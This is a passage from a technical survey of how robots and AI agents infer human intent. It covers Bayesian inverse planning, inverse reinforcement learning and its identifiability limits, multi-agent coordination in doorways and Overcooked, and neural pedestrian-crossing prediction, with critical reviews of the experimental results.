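Estimating β keeps the system from being sure that the goal is the bottle, though the system still does not identify the spoon as the goal. It also makes the system somewhat less confident when the person does want the cup, because four steps are not enough to prove that someone is acting efficiently.

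Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues prefer "model confidence". In one of their examples, a person walks around spilled coffee that the robot cannot detect. The person is behaving sensibly, but β falls because the robot's model doesn't include the spill. An explanation of a low β should therefore be "this movement doesn't match any route I know", not "this person is behaving erratically". An engineer also can't tell from β alone whether the model lacks a goal or an obstacle, or whether the person hesitated.

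To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the estimated β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around the spill, the drone with the estimated β usually kept farther from them and finished sooner. When people headed for an unlisted goal, the distances were similar, but the drone with the estimated β was several seconds faster.

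The safety benefit appeared in one of the three situations. The fixed values were also extreme, and a moderate value might have been harder to beat. The walks were recordings, so nobody could step aside for the drone or be startled by it.

The method was slow at first because it had to go through every place the person might be. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each walker has a goal and a value of β sampled from the current belief, and takes steps that fit them. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, which allows about 125 predictions a second for one person. Speed matters because a person and a robot can get a quarter of a metre closer in a tenth of a second.

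Lu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, with up to five people walking between changing goals. At first, the robot was too cautious because the predicted positions of several people filled most of the free space. They reduced this problem by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. They also reset the robot's belief about a person's goal whenever that person left a goal, so that evidence about the last destination did not affect the prediction of the next one.

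The robot still had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking people and differences between the model and real behaviour. Some predicted paths went straight through obstacles, and people often changed their paths because of the robot, which the model does not allow for. The trials did not compare the method with a fixed β, so they show that it can run in a crowded room but not that it makes the robot safer there.

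### Inferring where other vehicles are going

Driving suits inverse planning because roads limit where a vehicle can go and what its driver can sensibly do. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) presents IGP2, a system that infers the goals of nearby vehicles and uses them to plan its own driving. It treats the places where the visible roads end, such as the exits of a junction, as each vehicle's possible goals. It can also add temporary goals, such as stopping to let another car in.

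IGP2 then plans two trips to each goal. One is the best trip from where it first observed the vehicle. The other follows the vehicle's actual path up to now and continues in the best way from there. Each trip gets a reward that depends on driving time, sudden changes in acceleration, how sharply the path curves, and the distance to the car in front. The likelihood of the goal is

exp(β × (reward of the actual path with its best continuation − reward of the best trip))

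with β fixed at 1. This is the extra-cost rule again, with rewards in place of costs. To keep the planning manageable, IGP2 builds every trip from a short list of manoeuvres, such as following a lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way and stopping.

Suppose the car ahead moves from the left lane to the right lane before a junction. Changing lanes would have been pointless if its driver wanted to go straight on, so IGP2 lowers the probability of that goal and raises the probability that the car will turn right. IGP2 can then predict that the car will slow down for the turn, and plan an early lane change to avoid getting stuck behind it.

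IGP2's planner simulates many possible futures, drawing the other vehicles' goals in each one according to their probabilities. In simulations of a junction, IGP2 took 7.2 seconds on average to get through. A version that assumed other cars would keep their speed took 9.8 seconds, and one that always waited for the priority lanes to clear took 12.9 seconds. The inference helped because IGP2 could pull out when it inferred that another car was waiting to turn.

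Albrecht and colleagues also tried a version that planned only for each vehicle's most likely goal and path. It was slightly faster in some cases, but it collided in 2–3% of runs when another car slowed down as if to exit or stop and then suddenly accelerated. The full version had no collisions because it had also planned for the less likely goals. A display that shows only the top goal would hide the uncertainty that the full version accounted for.

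The simulated drivers suited IGP2 unusually well because they chose from the same manoeuvres it uses for its own planning. Real drivers miss exits, change lanes for no reason and forget to turn off their indicators. A simulated detector also gave IGP2 each car's probable manoeuvre. The results are therefore good evidence that knowing drivers' goals improves planning, but weaker evidence that IGP2 would infer those goals correctly on a real road.

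Albrecht and colleagues extract explanations that compare the likely goal with the alternatives. In the junction example, the reason is that the other car slowed down and waited, which would make no sense if its driver wanted to turn left or go straight. This kind of reason is useful because an engineer can check it with a calculation. The engineer could plan the trip straight ahead, calculate how much reward the driver would lose by waiting if the goal were to go straight, and express that loss as a weight of evidence.

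But these explanations are captions for pictures of four scenarios, and Albrecht and colleagues did not test whether they helped anyone. One caption also goes beyond what the system calculated. When a car stops and leaves a gap, the system adds stopping as a goal, which Albrecht and colleagues interpret in the caption as the driver wanting to let IGP2's car in. The system would calculate the same numbers if the driver had stalled or was looking at a phone. A faithful explanation would be only that stopping there didn't fit any of the car's other goals. Other systems infer vehicle goals with decision trees instead of planning.

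### When people's values are unknown

All these calculations assume that the designer knows what people try to minimise. On the grid, this is the number of steps. A real user may take a longer route to keep a full cup away from a laptop. A model that counts only distance would treat the detour as inefficient or as evidence for a different goal.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates these preferences from recorded behaviour. The designer chooses features of a path, such as its length and how many of its squares are next to the laptop. The reward of a path is a weighted sum, θ · f(path), where f(path) lists the feature values and θ lists the weights to be estimated. A negative weight means that the person tries to avoid that feature.

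Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a distribution over paths whose average features match those in the recordings. Many distributions would do this, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it assumes the least beyond the match itself. When actions have predictable results, this leads back to a Boltzmann model:

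P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. To find the weights, the software starts with a guess and computes the features it would expect of someone with those weights. It then changes the weights according to the difference from the recordings:

new θ = old θ + η × (average features in the recordings − features expected under old θ)

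where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The difference in brackets is the gradient of the average log-likelihood, so moving along it makes the recorded paths more probable.

For example, suppose the weights are −1.0 for each step and −0.2 for each square next to the laptop. The model's expected averages per reach are then 11 steps and 2 squares next to the laptop, while the recorded averages are 12 steps and 0.5 squares. If η is 0.1, the weight for steps changes by 0.1 × (12 − 11), to −0.9, and the weight for the laptop changes by 0.1 × (0.5 − 2), to −0.35. The new weights describe someone who minds distance slightly less and minds passing near the laptop considerably more. The software repeats this update until the expected and recorded averages match.

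Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned how the drivers weighed different kinds of roads and turns, then used the weights to predict routes and to infer destinations from partial trips. The weights can also serve as an explanation, since a statement like "this user avoids the laptop" is easy to understand. But they cover only the features the designer thought of. If the user is really avoiding the laptop's trailing cable, the method may still put a strong weight on the laptop.

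### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Different values can produce the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so a zero reward fits every recording. The Boltzmann model rules this case out because it predicts random movement when the reward is zero. But in that model, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether someone cares a lot and is a little careless, or cares less and is more careful.

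Less obviously, recordings can fail to distinguish two rewards even when β is known. For example, every recorded reach might start on the left half of the table and end at a cup on the right half. Under reward A, the person gains 10 for reaching the cup and loses 1 per step. Reward B is the same, except that the person also gains 5 whenever the hand crosses to the right half and loses 5 whenever it crosses back. Every complete reach crosses to the right once more than it crosses back, so reward B adds exactly 5 to its total. Adding the same amount to every path leaves the paths' probabilities unchanged, so more recordings of the same kind would never distinguish the two rewards.

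They do lead to different predictions when the table changes. Suppose a second cup is now on the left, three steps away, while the cup on the right is seven steps away. Under reward A, the left cup is worth 7 and the right cup 3, so the person takes the left one. Under reward B, the right cup is worth 8, so the person reaches across the table. A robot that had learned reward B would predict all the old reaches well but would help with the wrong cup in the new arrangement.

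Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue more generally that an observer sees only behaviour, which depends on both what a person values and how they turn those values into actions. Suppose the user steers toward the tissues and then turns to the cup. They may want the cup and steer imprecisely, or they may want exactly this route, including the turn, and follow it perfectly. They could even want to avoid the cup but always do the opposite of what would achieve their aims. The Boltzmann formula allows this last explanation because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves β × reward unchanged.

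Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One such explanation is that a person wants to do exactly what they do, which requires only a description of their behaviour. A realistic explanation has to describe the person's values and particular weaknesses, so it will probably be longer.

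This matters little when the user is choosing between a cup and a bottle, because the designer has already made the reasonable assumptions that the user wants one of the objects and that β is positive. It becomes a practical problem when people make systematic errors. If a tremor constantly pushes a user's joystick to the right, a Boltzmann model cannot represent that push, since it assumes only that serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The model may infer that the user likes objects on the right, and changing β will not correct this error.

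Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observing behaviour alone. For example, a designer could assume that when a user pulls the stick back and says "no", the movement just before was an error. Researchers could also run a calibration task, in which they tell the user what to reach for and measure how the steering differs from a good route. This would reveal the tremor, provided the user steers the same way when pursuing their own goals.

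Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn people's biases from data with a neural network that imitates planning. In their simulations, this could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact planner, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

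Observing people in several environments helps distinguish reward A from reward B. A single reach with cups on both sides of the table would be good evidence about which reward is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions, so it doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's alternative explanations, which can fit behaviour in every environment.

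A system can also learn what people want by asking them. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes software that asks people which of two movements they prefer, choosing the pairs whose answers should narrow down the weights most. An assistive arm could show the user a short path past the laptop and a longer one around it, and learn from one answer what might otherwise take many reaches. Answers are behaviour too, so the system still has to assume that people usually say what they want. That assumption is easier to defend than one about steering, especially for a user who cannot always move their hands as they intend. A user who can say "I wanted the cup, but my hand slipped" distinguishes the goal from the mistake, which the system could not do from the joystick data.

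## Inferring intent when several people and machines respond to each other

Basic inverse planning assumes that nobody else affects a person's choices. This assumption is reasonable for a user reaching for a cup, but not for a woman walking toward a narrow doorway while a delivery robot approaches from the other side. Whether she intends to go through now or wait depends on what she expects the robot to do, so her intent and the robot's plan are coupled.

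The robot's prediction can also change the behaviour it predicts. If the robot stops because it predicts that a person will go first, the person probably will go first, and the prediction will look correct even if they had been about to stop for the robot. Joystick users can likewise change their input when they see which goal the robot has inferred. An engineer who checks these predictions against what happened next can't tell how many came true because of the robot.

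### Two agents at a doorway

Suppose only one of them fits through the doorway at a time, and the woman is slightly closer to it. Each can go or wait, and the table shows how many seconds each would lose.

| | Woman goes | Woman waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | Robot 6, woman 6 | Robot 0, woman 3 |
| Robot waits | Robot 1, woman 0 | Robot 4, woman 4 |

When two agents approaching a doorway forecast each other's movements separately, each assumes that the other will carry on as before. Both are moving, so each expects the other to keep going. Waiting would lose less time than meeting in the doorway, so both stop and lose 4 seconds. Each then expects the other to stay still, so both set off, meet in the doorway and lose another 6 seconds.

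A joint forecast assigns probabilities to pairs of actions. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 can base these probabilities on the total time lost. "Woman first" loses 1 second and gets a probability of 0.88, while "robot first" loses 3 seconds and gets 0.12. The other two pairs together get less than 0.001. The robot therefore slows down, losing 1 second, and the woman sees this and walks through without losing any time.

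This works because the woman is closer. Both "woman first" and "robot first" are Nash equilibria, meaning neither the woman nor the robot could save time by changing only their own choice. If they were equally close and lost equal time by waiting, the two equilibria would be equally probable, and either the woman or the robot would have to give a signal.

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, reports a similar case in which a robot stopped among pedestrians, who could not tell whether it was going or yielding. They started to walk around it on both sides, but then the robot started moving too, so a mother and child had to hurry to get past.

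According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot with perfect forecasts of everyone's path can get stuck if its software has no model of cooperation. If a steady stream of people is coming through the doorway, the robot correctly predicts that each person will keep walking, so it keeps waiting. Someone might let it in if it edged forward, but forecasts made separately for each person cannot represent that possibility.

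*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) treats moving through a crowd as a joint decision. The software evaluates combinations of paths for the robot and the people around it, starting with how probable each path is on its own. For every moment, it multiplies the probability of the combination by 1 − exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between the robot and a person, and γ determines how much room they leave each other. This factor is 0 if they would be in the same place and close to 1 if they would be far apart. The most probable combination includes a forecast for the people and the robot's next move.

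### How much people cooperate

A joint forecast can fail if people don't do their part to avoid collisions. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants carried blocks between small tables in a square 3.5 metres wide while a robot drove among them. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep their speed and direction. The other two allowed for people and the robot adjusting to each other. One of these used a neural network to forecast everyone's movement together, and the other used a planner called CoHAN to work out cooperative paths for the people and the robot.

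Neither joint method clearly improved the team's productivity, and the robot that ignored people did better than both. Stratton and colleagues also measured how much the robot and the people each moved to avoid a collision, where a negative score means moving toward one. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04, so the people there were not cooperating on average. CoHAN, which assumes that both sides cooperate equally, had an average forecast error of 0.95 metres in Toulouse and 1.51 metres in Michigan.

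The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot about 25, which may be why people gave way more in Toulouse. But the participants and their cultures differed too, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size.

People also moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, and some said it "seemed more predictable", since people know they have to do the adapting if a robot never does. However, they felt more discomfort with it than with the neural network version. The robot's top speed was also only 0.3 metres per second, and leaving all the avoiding to people would be dangerous at higher speeds.

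People may also need to know how a robot is about to pass them, not only its final destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) found that, in head-on hallway encounters, people changed speed less when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it did not. Signalling the final destination worked less well than adapting the passing side to the pedestrian. The study did not directly measure what pedestrians inferred, so they may simply have found the movement easier to avoid.

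### Reasoning about what the other expects

The woman's choice depends on what she thinks the robot will do, which may depend on what she thinks the robot expects of her. A modeller can cut off this regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent just keeps walking. A level-1 agent assumes the other is at level 0, so it waits. A level-2 agent assumes the other will wait, so it goes, and a level-3 agent assumes the other will go, so it waits.

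Thinking further ahead does not help by itself, because the choice alternates between waiting and going with each level. Two agents at level 1 both wait, and two at level 2 both go. They pass smoothly only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even one. A robot can infer the woman's level, just as it would infer a goal. If she slows down early, an odd level becomes more probable, and the robot can go. Its explanation would be "she is slowing down because she expects me to go". But levels 1 and 3 produce the same movement here, so the robot can't tell how far ahead she is thinking.

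Such reasoning is manageable in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a program can list every possibility, but a walking person can take countless paths. *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the regress by assuming that the person has a simple model of both parties, in which each has a top speed and a preferred distance to keep. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium under these assumptions to forecast both the path the person will take and the path the person expects the robot to take. After each step, it compares both forecasts with what happened and adjusts the speeds and distances.

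Liao and colleagues first tested *AToM* on a simulated person who met the robot at a doorway 15 times and became more aggressive over the rounds. With a standard model in which people are attracted to their goal and repelled by obstacles, the robot collided in 7 rounds. With *AToM*, it waited when the person was about to go first. They then had ten people each walk through a doorway 20 times while a real robot also came through. There were no collisions, and the robot became faster when a person behaved consistently. One participant always went first after round 5, while another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but was giving way by the end.

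The trials with people did not include a comparison method, so they cannot show that modelling people's expectations made the difference. The software was also given everyone's destination and only had to infer how they would get there. Its forecast of what the person expects could make an easily understood explanation, such as "she thinks I will wait", but nobody asked the participants what they expected. The software chooses the expectation that best fits the movement, so someone who walks faster because they are late could look like someone who trusts the robot more.

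Some researchers train agents to infer intent without writing down a model of the other party. In *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), software agents learn to infer goals from their own past behaviour and then apply the same inference to others. The method has so far been tested only in simulation.

### Planning with an uncertain belief

The simplest way for a robot to act on an inferred intent is to treat its partner's most probable goal as certain and help with it. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, instead trained an agent to plan using the probabilities of all the possible goals. If two tasks are almost equally likely to be the partner's next one, such an agent can start on a third, or take a route that leaves it free to do either.

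Lin and colleagues tested the agent in a maze of 64 squares, which it shared with a simulated person. The team earned 100 points for each of nine tasks and lost 2 points for every step. The agent's neural network received both positions, a list of finished tasks and the probability that the person was heading for each task. They also tried giving the agent the person's true intent, or no information about it.

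| Average reward | True intent | Inferred intent | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with the whole belief | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Treating the likeliest intent as certain | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |

The agent that planned with its whole belief did best in every column, but inferring the intent improved its reward by only 1.8 points, less than the penalty for a single step. For the agent that treated its best guess as certain, inference improved the reward by 8.7 points. So in this maze, most of the benefit came from planning for uncertainty. The network also had access to the person's position, which may have provided much of the information it needed.

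The simulated person planned as if alone, without waiting for the agent or predicting what it would do. The results therefore show how to plan around a partner whose intent is uncertain, but not one who is also adapting. Lin and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

### Partners learned from recorded play

Another approach is to record people working together, train a model to imitate them, and then train an agent with that model as its partner. The best-known experiments are in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

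Carroll and colleagues argued that training agents by having them play against copies of themselves suits competition better than cooperation. Agents trained this way had already beaten experts at Go and other competitive games. An agent benefits when an opponent makes an unexpected mistake, but when a partner makes one, both lose. In one of their examples, an agent expects its partner to choose the best option and plans for a reward of 8, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1.

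To build their model of a person, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to copy the players' actions. Sixty people recruited online then each played with one of three types of agent: one trained with copies of itself, one trained in a small population of agents, or one trained with the human model. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01).

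That analysis left out 41 games, including some in which people mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the self-trained agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The weaker result is relevant because people outside a laboratory will also test a robot's limits.

The self-trained agent's failures were easy to recognise. In one kitchen, it used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it would only go round the kitchen in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller with real people than in simulation. A team can therefore score well even when the person does all the adapting. The agent trained with the human model could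 not take advantage of people's ability to learn, because the model always behaved the same way.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained Overcooked agents to influence what their human partners did. This influence makes a person's intent harder to infer from their behaviour. If an agent leaves dishes next to someone and that person starts delivering soup, the person's behaviour partly reflects the agent's plan.

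### How human-like the training partners must be

Later experiments suggest that in Overcooked, having varied training partners matters more than having partners that closely imitate people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately and saved each one as a beginner, halfway through training and at the end. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soup than an agent trained with a model of a human player, and people preferred it. When the beginner and halfway versions were both left out of training, average deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

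This test of human data could have been stronger, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half the data to train the partner model. They still confirmed that a human model was better than self-training alone.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations, but thought it unlikely. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that a lack of such variety explains much of the difficulty agents have with unfamiliar partners. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, self-trained agents scored 163 with the partner they had trained with and 59 with agents from other training runs. The researchers then started training games from a wide range of situations that had come up between unfamiliar partners. Although the agents still practised only with themselves,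 their scores rose to 184 with their own partner and 140 with unfamiliar ones. No people took part, so these scores measure how well agents work with other agents.

Training partners need to vary in their preferences as well as their mistakes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) trained agents with partners that had hidden biases. When paired with a scripted partner that put onions everywhere in Counter Circuit, its agent scored 107.5, compared with 63.7 for the method of Strouse and colleagues. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reported that an agent that adapts to its partner's behaviour scored 22% to 47% higher with real people than a competing method. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested its agents with 40 people, also found that training with varied, imperfect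 partners helped.

Human-like models matter more when success depends on shared conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found that even agents that started from a model of human play became weak or incompatible with people when further training did not penalise departures from human play.

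None of this requires an explicit belief about the partner's goal. Carroll and colleagues' human model predicts the partner's next action, and the agent trained with it chooses a response. Such an agent can fill the other pot at the right moment without containing any statement like "she is going to use the bottom pot" that a designer could show the person.

### Building from two private views

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) combined an explicit belief of this kind with a language model in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and a robot arm took turns building a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. To place pieces well, the robot had to infer what the person's picture showed.

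The software started with four candidate pictures, each with a probability of 0.25. For each candidate, a language model predicted what a person with that picture might do next, then rated how well the predictions matched the person's actual moves. The software used these ratings in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule and passed the updated belief to the parts of the system that planned moves and talked with the person. Separate rule-based code checked that each move was physically possible.

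This method is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner and the Boltzmann model. It avoids solving a difficult planning problem for every hypothesis about what people intend. But a black-box model now predicts what people would do, so an engineer can read the resulting probabilities without being able to check why the model gave a move a high probability under a particular hypothesis.

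Only five people took part, all graduate students aged 25 to 30. Each worked with the full system, with a version that did not infer the person's picture, and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning with another agent.

| Version | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
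| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The relevant comparison for goal inference is between the first two rows, which differ by 1.2 steps and 3.8 points of trust. With only five people, one unusually quick or slow participant could account for much of the difference. The software updated its probabilities only twice per task. The average probability of the correct picture rose each time, which is encouraging but doesn't show how the method would perform over a longer task or with more candidate pictures.

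The difference from the reinforcement learning agent is large, but goal inference is not the only possible reason for it. The other two versions could talk with participants, while this agent received no speech input. Four participants gave up on it in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its average of 10.2 steps is not a completion time. In simulation, it finished every task in five steps with the partner it had trained with, but finished none with a language model as its partner. Carroll and colleagues had found the same weakness in self-trained agents seven years earlier.

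### People who hide their goals

The people described so far have had no reason to mislead the system. A wheelchair user wants the robot arm to infer correctly which cup to fetch, but someone trying to get past airport security may want to hide where they are going.

People can also have hidden goals without meaning to deceive anyone. In recordings made for *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, one Overcooked player received a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters. The other player didn't know this and couldn't predict their partner's actions, and the paper reports that the team played less well as a result. An observer who assumed that both players wanted only to deliver soup would think the first player was inefficient, although the extra trips earned that player the reward.

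Someone who wants to hide a goal can often do so without taking any extra steps. On the grid from the earlier examples, the hand starts at (0, 0), the cup is at (7, 3) and the bottle is at (8, −2). Seven steps to the right lie on a shortest route to both objects, so after those steps the extra-cost formula still gives each a probability of about 0.5. Only the last three steps reveal which object the person wants.

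Someone who wants the bottle can actively mislead the system by taking two extra steps. If they start by moving three steps right and one up, the formula with β at 2 gives the cup a probability of 0.98. The bluff is more convincing when the designer assumes people are more efficient. Estimating β during the movement doesn't help at first, because every step fits the cup and makes the person look efficient, so the estimate falls only when they turn toward the bottle.

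A designer can allow for bluffing by adding it to the likelihood. Suppose that one person in five hides their goal by first heading for the other object, and ignore the tissues. The same four steps are then good evidence for someone who honestly wants the cup, but also for a bluffer who wants the bottle:

- cup: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.80
- bottle: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.22

The probability that the cup is the goal is now about 0.79. As long as a bluffer would also take more steps toward the cup, those steps can raise the probability only to 0.8. For the same reason, the system becomes less certain about the goals of the honest majority and helps them later.

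The one-in-five figure can't come from the movement itself. The best bluff also changes once people know that the system allows for bluffing. Someone who wants the bottle could then head straight for it and hope that the system interprets this as a bluff. This is nested reasoning again, and the designer must decide where to stop it. An explanation should show that choice, for example by saying "probably the cup, unless this person is hiding their goal".

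## Predicting intent with neural networks and language models

Inverse planning requires a designer to list the possible goals and define a cost function for the actions. This works badly for a pedestrian standing still at the kerb, because the extra-cost formula has no movement to compare. A neural predictor does not need a cost function. Researchers train it on thousands of recorded cases and their outcomes, and it learns which patterns tend to come before each outcome.

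Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross the road is a good example because researchers have tested dozens of networks on the same two datasets, JAAD and PIE. These networks usually predict the crossing itself, even when their designers say they predict intention.

### From video to a probability

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical network. It takes 16 frames from a car's camera, about half a second of video, and predicts whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

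Each frame supplies 41 numbers about movement. Four give the corners of a box around the pedestrian, 36 give the positions of joints such as the knees and shoulders, and one is the car's speed. Each frame also supplies four images: a close-up of the pedestrian, a map that labels every part of the scene as road, pavement, vehicle and so on, and a depth map for each of these views.

An encoder then condenses each input into a list of numbers. One encoder processes the images, and another processes the movement data frame by frame while keeping a running summary of earlier frames. This gives three lists per frame, two for the images and one for the movement. To fuse them, the network calculates how relevant the lists are to one another, ignores the weakest connections and mixes the rest. A further layer combines the 16 frames into a single score, z. The last step converts this score into a probability:

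p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.85 gives 0.70. The software predicts a crossing when the probability is 0.5 or higher.

During training, the software penalises each prediction p, the estimated probability of crossing, by −log(p) if the pedestrian crossed and −log(1 − p) if not. A prediction of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11 if the person crosses and 2.30 if they don't. The software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty, in which examples of the rarer outcome count more. No one specifies what the pedestrian wants or why they might wait.

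Other designs use different inputs. *ACIT* (Li and Müller, 2025) adds optical flow, which records how each part of the picture shifts between frames. *TrajFusionNet+* first forecasts where the pedestrian's box will be over the next two seconds, then draws the forecast onto the image. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) replaces the images with labels, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at the car and whether there is a crosswalk. The datasets' human annotators supplied these labels, but a car would have to estimate them and would sometimes get them wrong.

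### How accurate the predictions are

Suppose that 30 of 100 pedestrians cross. A network predicts 28 crossings and gets 24 of them right. Its precision is 24/28, or 0.86, and its recall is 24/30, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.83

Its accuracy is 0.90, because it also classified 66 of the 70 non-crossers correctly. But a program that never predicted a crossing would have an accuracy of 0.70, so accuracy alone can be misleading. Another measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

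The table shows accuracy, AUC and F1 for predictions one to two seconds ahead. The smaller version of JAAD contains only the 686 pedestrians with behaviour labels, and the full version adds 2,100 bystanders who do not cross.

| Network | PIE | JAAD, full | JAAD, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Müller, 2025 | not tested | 0.89, 0.83, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.62, 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 0.90, 0.89, 0.82 | 0.93, 0.96, 0.84 | 0.74, 0.70, 0.80 |
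| Rahman and colleagues, 2026 | 0.92, 0.90, 0.83 | 0.91, 0.85, 0.76 | 0.74, 0.70, 0.83 |
| *TrajFusionNet+*, 2026 | 0.93, 0.91, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.86, 0.73 | not reported |

The results on the smaller version of JAAD are weaker than they look. Of its 686 pedestrians, 495 cross, so a program that always predicted a crossing would have an accuracy of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84. The proportion who cross may be slightly different in the test clips, but the network's F1 of 0.83 is clearly unimpressive. Its AUC of 0.70 is more informative. If we pair a pedestrian who crosses with one who doesn't, the network ranks them in the wrong order three times in ten.

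Small differences between networks are also unreliable. When Li and colleagues trained their network five times with different random starting points, its AUC on PIE had a standard deviation of 0.03, as large as many of the gaps between competing networks. Progress on PIE has slowed, and the best accuracy and F1 in the table only equal those the PedFormer network achieved in 2023.

One to two seconds is also less warning than a surprised driver needs to stop. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculate that stopping takes 2.5 to 3.4 seconds from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. Yet only 14 of the 40 papers they surveyed tested predictions more than two seconds ahead. They retrained TrEP, a 2023 network that uses the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed, and tested on PIE how well it predicted at several distances into the future. Its F1 score fell from 0.75 at one second ahead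 to 0.62 at four.

### Learning to model other agents

The crossing networks use half a second of video of a person they have no earlier data on. Earlier work, beginning with *Machine Theory of Mind* by Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), tried to learn what a particular agent is like from its past behaviour. That paper introduced a network called ToMnet.

ToMnet was trained on the trajectories of simple software agents that moved around small grids and collected coloured objects. One part of the network condensed an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that described its character. A second part summarised what the agent had done so far in the current episode. A third part combined both summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move and which object it would collect. ToMnet received neither the agents' goals nor any rule for planning, so it had to learn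 the regularities from the trajectories.

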